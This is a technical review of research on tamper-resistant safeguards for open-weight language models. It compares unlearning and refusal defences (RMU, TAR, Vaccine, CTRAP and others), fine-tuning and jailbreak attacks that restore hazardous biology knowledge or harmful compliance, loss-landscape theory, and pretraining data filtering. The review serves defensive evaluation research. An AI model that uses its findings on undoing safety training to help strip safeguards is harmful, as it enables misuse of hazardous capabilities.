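In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that resist fine-tuning also resist unfamiliar prompts, in which case one test could serve for both. They mainly studied models trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each training run, which made 65 models with the addition of one released TAR model. They then tried five input attacks and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning for at most 50 steps.

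The table shows accuracy on the hazardous biology questions for the best version from some of the methods. Guessing gives 25%. The last column is a rating of general conversation out of 10.

| Training | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with perturbed activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
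| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Perturbing the activations during RMU brought no visible benefit. Tampering restored 32 points with the perturbation and 31 without it, and the best input attack restored 7 points with it and 8 without. TAR again resisted tampering best, but the model could barely hold a conversation, with an MT-Bench rating of 1.2.

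Fine-tuning did give a cautious upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an input attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A model that resists fine-tuning is therefore likely to resist such prompts.

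A model that fails the fine-tuning test may still resist input attacks. Almost every usable model fails that test, so the upper estimate it gives of vulnerability to input attacks is often far too high. The estimate can also rank models wrongly. Representation rerouting did worse than RMU under tampering (66% against 57%, where lower is better) but better under input attacks (28% against 34%).

Gentler kinds of tampering better predicted how well input attacks would succeed. Success rates for perturbed embeddings, perturbed activations, pruning (removing some of the weights) and harmless fine-tuning all rose and fell with those of the input attacks. For the secret attack, only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly. Adding tampering results to input results improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the fit from 0.77 to 0.83 (1 is perfect), but did not improve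 predictions of the average one. The 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

Che and colleagues tested refusals on only nine models, including the released LAT and TAR versions. Fine-tuning worked better than the best of the five input attacks on all but one, a model deliberately trained to comply. Resistance to tampering did not clearly correlate with resistance to those five attacks, though the success of some kinds of tampering did correlate with the success of a stronger multi-turn attack. So there is little evidence that a refusal model's TamperBench score would predict how it handles a new jailbreak.

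### Protection against one kind of attack

The defences mostly protect against the kind of disturbance that their inventors simulated. LAT and ReFAT make jailbreaks less successful but do little against fine-tuning. TAR does more against fine-tuning, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that it made the model easier to jailbreak. Even among attacks on published weights, protection against one doesn't reliably extend to others. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attacks involving no fine-tuning raised success rates against fine-tuning defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that tamper resistance requires more than resistance to fine-tuning, because someone who runs a model on their own computer may not need to change its weights.

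Casper, O'Brien and colleagues observe that existing adversarial methods each train against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that training against a more diverse set might generalize better. TAR provides some support for this, because training against its two-stage attack also helped against other attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also raise the possibility that training at this late stage can't deeply remove some kinds of knowledge, in which case more variety would help only up to a point.

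### What TamperBench leaves out

The models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and all five released defences start from the same model. Larger models could be more or less resistant to tampering. Within the Qwen3 base models, the average score after malicious attacks rose from 0.76 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.84 at 8 billion, while refusal rates stayed close to 10%. The larger model gave better answers, so a small model's lower score is not a sign of stronger safeguards. Tests on very large models are rare. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

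TamperBench also focuses on refusals, so it can't show whether a model has kept any wider disposition after tampering. Its results don't include the sharpness-aware versions of DPO, continuous adversarial preference optimization or personality training. Because it reports the most harmful acceptable model from each search, it doesn't show how long a defence lasted, which matters if the aim is to make attacks require more effort. *TamperTest* (2026) instead measures safety throughout the fine-tuning run and combines the measurements into a single figure. It also found failures in existing defences.

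## Testing the defences under longer fine-tuning

Zloczower and colleagues tracked how long each defence lasted, which TamperBench did not. They continued a single attack for 3,375 steps and recorded how harmful and how capable each model was along the way.

### Four ways to prepare for an attacker

Before running the attacks, Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by the loss each one minimizes. Twelve aim to stop harmful training from working, as do the defences in the earlier sections. The other three let it work but try to make it ruin the model. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and useful tasks point in opposite directions. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated subject, so that unlearning this habit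 should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

All fifteen build on an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which rewards refusals of harmful requests and good answers to harmless ones. Their additions to that loss fit four templates:

| Template | Loss | Examples | Where the protection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | $\max_{\delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning | A small region around the released model |
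| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise | The activations that existed during training |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | Booster, Antibody, TAR, CTRAP | The path of a short simulated attack |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD | A trained link between harmful progress and lost capability |

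L_c is the loss on harmless tasks and L_h is the loss on harmful answers. R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations on harmful text. θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, and R penalizes whatever the defender does not want in those weights. The sorting is approximate, since Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under bounded perturbations but also describe it as a look-ahead defence.

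Each template prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who stays within a cap on δ or takes a fixed number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues expect the protection to erode once further training moves the weights past that limit. Their argument shows that the training loss provides no guarantee beyond the limit, but it does not show that the protection must fail there. The prediction needs a test because a defence can generalize beyond its simulated attacks, as TAR's did on hazardous knowledge.

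### Seventy-two continued attacks

They built six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned every model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs, at three learning rates, giving 72 defended runs. At 21 checkpoints, a judge used StrongREJECT to score the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests. They measured capability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

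SAM-based unlearning is the only defence in the study that takes its loss from preference optimization. Fan and colleagues used the method to unlearn biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to refusals. They treated harmful answers as the rejected ones under NPO and added ordinary training on safe answers and harmless instructions. This is the closest the study comes to testing adversarial perturbation during preference optimization, though NPO uses only rejected answers and doesn't compare them with preferred ones.

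In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. The rise mostly came within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one ended at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that starts close to zero can hardly move in any other direction. The Llama-3.1 result is stronger evidence. By the end of fine-tuning, the defences made practically no difference to that model, whichever template they used.

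Some attacks made the model more harmful without reducing its capability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. With CTRAP on Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the collapse that CTRAP is supposed to cause did not happen. VAA on Qwen3-8B came closer to ruining the attacked model, although it was not designed to do so. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. That is about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the final model would be of little use to an attacker.

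### The defence that held

Zephyr defended with VAA is an exception, because its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. But its capability at release was 0.425, against 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, and at the highest learning rate it ended at 0.378. If guessing gives about 0.25, VAA had removed more than half of Zephyr's margin over guessing before any attack.

Damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain why the defended Zephyr didn't learn harmful answers. On Qwen3, VAA started with a similar capability of 0.455, and harmfulness still climbed to 0.363. The resistance came from something about the combination of VAA and Zephyr. Fine-tuning the defended Zephyr on a harmless task would help to show whether it resists only harmful data or can't learn anything new.

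Perturbing the NPO loss produced no such exception. On Zephyr, the SAM-based model was already more harmful at release than the other defended versions. In Fan and colleagues' biology tests, the attacker showed the model at most 60 examples, counting repeats, compared with 27,000 in the longer attack. Even in the short tests, the advantage of adversarial perturbation over random noise was uneven. After 40 examples, SAM and random noise both left the model wrong on 50% of the biology questions, compared with 39% for NPO alone.

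Each of the 72 runs used a single random seed, and all used the same dataset and training objective. Zloczower and colleagues varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples the attacker had. They tested no defence based on information removal, and they chose the settings for four of the defences partly by accuracy on the same capability questions that they report. VAA on Zephyr might still fail under an attack longer than three epochs. The early checkpoints come from a learning-rate schedule meant for the whole run, so they don't show the least training that an attacker would need.

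### How far a flat region reaches

The results fit the account in which long training carries a model out of its protected region, but they would also fit a cruder one in which these defences never did much. A more direct check is to ask how large the protected region could be. Yang and colleagues, who perturb the DPO loss in ShaPO, extend the usual first-order expansion of the worst-case loss with a term for curvature:

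$$\max_{\|\epsilon_S\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon_S) \approx L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_S L(\theta)\|+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H_S)$$

S is the set of weights that ShaPO perturbs, and H_S is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights. λ_max is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, in the most sharply curved direction.

At the end of training the slope should be close to zero, which leaves only the curvature term. Moving the weights a distance d then raises the loss to at most L + ½λd². If τ is the level of loss at which behaviour turns unsafe, the model stays safe up to a distance of roughly

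$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2(\tau-L)}{\lambda}}$$

If L = 0.2 and τ = 1.0, the safe distance is √(1.6/4) = 0.63 at λ = 4 and √1.6 = 1.26 at λ = 1. Making the loss four times flatter only doubles the distance, and increasing it tenfold would require making the loss a hundred times flatter. Lowering the loss itself helps even less. At λ = 1, reducing L from 0.2 to zero extends the safe distance from 1.26 to 1.41.

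If we take the curvatures that Yang and colleagues measured on LLaMA-3-8B at face value and assume the same L and τ, the safe distance would be about 1.6 times as long after ShaPO as after DPO. An attacker whose steps all point in the same direction would need about 1.6 times as many steps, or a learning rate about 1.6 times as high.

Even this modest gain depends on several assumptions:

- The slope has to be zero. In the example with λ = 1, a remaining slope of 0.5 in the worst direction cuts the safe distance from 1.26 to 0.86.
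- The loss has to stay quadratic all the way to the threshold, although the approximation is only reliable for small changes.
- The attacker has to stay within S. The derivation uses the curvature over all the weights, but the final formula counts only the curvature in S. Fan and colleagues saw the cost of a similar mismatch in RMU, which changes only three layers. It was less robust than NPO with SAM, and they suggest that this is because the attacker can retrain every layer.
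- A single level of average loss has to separate safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour.

Flattening may also speed up the attack. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, point out that gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high for the curvature, so a flatter loss allows larger steps. In the simplest case, a convex loss, the best gradient method needs about

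$$k\approx D\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps, where D is the distance to the solution, Λ the largest curvature of the attacker's loss and ε the error that the attacker will accept. Dividing Λ by four halves the number of steps. The safe-distance formula uses the curvature of the defender's loss instead, so the two effects don't simply cancel. The objection is most serious for Booster and Antibody, which flatten the harmful loss itself. An attacker may be able to make up for a smaller gradient with a higher learning rate.

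Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also tried the opposite, making the loss so sharply curved that ordinary fine-tuning breaks down. This stopped every standard attack they ran. But they proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, and that the work required grows only linearly with the size of the model.

The table shows how quickly fine-tuning restores hazardous biology knowledge in several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gives the average number of steps until accuracy on multiple-choice questions passed 60%, with runs ending after 510 steps.

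| Defence | Accuracy at start | Lowest learning rate | 10 times as high | 30 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not reached | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | not reached | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached | 66 | 66 |

With SAM added to NPO, relearning took three more steps at the middle learning rate and 17 more at the highest, where the plain NPO runs varied by about 25 steps between seeds. At the lowest rate, neither model reached 60% accuracy, and accuracy ended at 45.6% with SAM and 50.6% without it. The adversarial perturbation may therefore slow relearning a little, but an attacker can speed it up far more by raising the learning rate. All four defences would have looked durable if they had been tested only at the lowest rate.

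### Why fine-tuning does not move at random

The safe-distance formula assumes that the weights move in the worst possible direction. A random direction would be of little concern. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves that if safety depends on m directions in a model with n weights, only about m/n of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. For a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 8 million, so an update of length 1 moves the model less than 0.0004 in the sensitive directions.

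Measurements show that small random changes to a model's weights are nearly harmless. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Safety stayed the same within a certain distance of the original weights, a region they call a basin, and then collapsed along with everything else they measured. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at one noise level.

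Along the worst direction found, a very short move destroyed all of the model's abilities at once. Fine-tuning directions were less destructive than this, but the basin was still narrower along the direction of an ordinary instruction dataset than along random directions. Along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful data, safety failed over a short distance while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, which is the result an attacker wants.

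Inside a basin, the benchmark score does not change at all, whereas the quadratic assumption would suggest that behaviour gets gradually worse. The probabilities of the answers do change smoothly, so a smooth loss with a threshold may still be a fair approximation. But a perfect refusal score doesn't show how close the model is to the edge of the basin.

It is easy to see why harmful data moves a model in sensitive directions, since its gradient points there from the first step. Harmless data is the harder case. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* explains it with three conditions, which together it calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

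1. Safety depends on a small number of sharply curved directions.
2. The gradient of the user's task initially has almost no component along them.
3. The curvature of the user's task turns the gradient towards them as training proceeds.

A toy model has two weights, a and b, both zero at release. Safety depends on b, and the loss on the user's task is −a − ab. At first, changing b has no effect on the loss, so training changes only a. Once a has grown, increasing b also lowers the loss, so training begins to change b too. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. A defence that checked only the first gradient would miss this change in b.

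The general version expands the path of training to second order, with g for the gradient of the user's loss:

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second can have a large one, so drift in those directions grows as t². The safety loss grows as the square of the drift, or t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the drift by four and the safety loss by sixteen, which could make a steady process look like a sudden failure.

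This makes flattening look even weaker. If the safety loss is proportional to λt⁴, dividing the curvature λ by four lets the user train only 1.4 times as long before reaching the same damage. Under a harmful attack, the drift grows in proportion to t, so the same flattening doubles that time. The 72 runs fall under this simpler case because their attacker used only harmful data.

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* fine-tuned two small models on harmless and harmful data. A judge rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

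| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 instructions chosen by their gradients | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
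| Harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Both sets of instructions come from the same harmless collection, but when all the weights were trainable, one raised the Llama model's score to 1.76 and the other to 3.70. The direction of the update matters, and the topic of the instructions is a poor predictor of that direction. The paper calls the decline unavoidable, but its table shows that LoRA training on mathematics left Llama's score almost unchanged, at 1.10 compared with 1.11 before.

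These results support part of the theory. The sensitive directions were few, as expected. When all the weights were trainable, a score for how much an update overlapped with those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones. However, the score missed the instructions chosen by their gradients, and it did not predict harm under LoRA, which is how Zloczower and colleagues ran their attacks. Nobody measured how the gradient itself turns, because that would take too much computation. The proof also covers only early training and, in its main form, assumes that the released model already performs the safe behaviour perfectly. The t⁴ law is therefore a plausible but unestablished account of why harmless data can do damage.

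### Knowledge that the model never had

Models can resist fine-tuning for much longer if they were never trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them. Filtering did not visibly reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

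They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after pretraining. Those defences included representation rerouting, with and without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid both versions, but it didn't give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

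Rosati, Zeng and colleagues got a much less favourable result for one of the filtered models. At their highest learning rate, the model passed 60% on the biology questions after 126 steps, about twice as many as TAR or NPO with SAM needed. At the middle rate, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but that rate is about the lowest at which its unfiltered counterpart learns at all. The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A fine-tuned model might learn such tricks quickly without learning much biology. Filtering probably lasts longer than perturbation, but how much longer depends on the test.

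A trained preference is easier to reverse because it only changes how likely the model is to use abilities it already has. Under DPO with β = 0.1, for example, an implicit reward of −0.7 means that a harmful answer has become about 1,100 times less likely than under the reference model. The model can still write that answer, so the attacker only has to cancel that factor. A tendency to comply can also spread from one request to another, so a few examples may be enough.

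An attacker has more work to do when a model lacks knowledge than when it only withholds it. A model that has read every cookbook but declines to share recipes needs only a little fine-tuning, whereas one that has never read about cooking has to learn the recipes. Training on other subjects won't teach it those recipes, so someone has to collect them. O'Brien and colleagues report that the research datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to build, and they regard data, not computing time, as the likely bottleneck.

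The filtered models lost their advantage when the attacker put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because they could use the passage. Representation rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and such passages. These tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless proxy knowledge, and the models were weaker than others of their size.

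Filtering also seems to do little to protect preferences. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt full of bad examples could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, while a propensity such as rudeness or willingness to comply can arise without any particular document. Refusal and any wider value that preference training might instil are propensities in this sense. The explanation is still a conjecture, because different groups did the two kinds of filtering and used different models.
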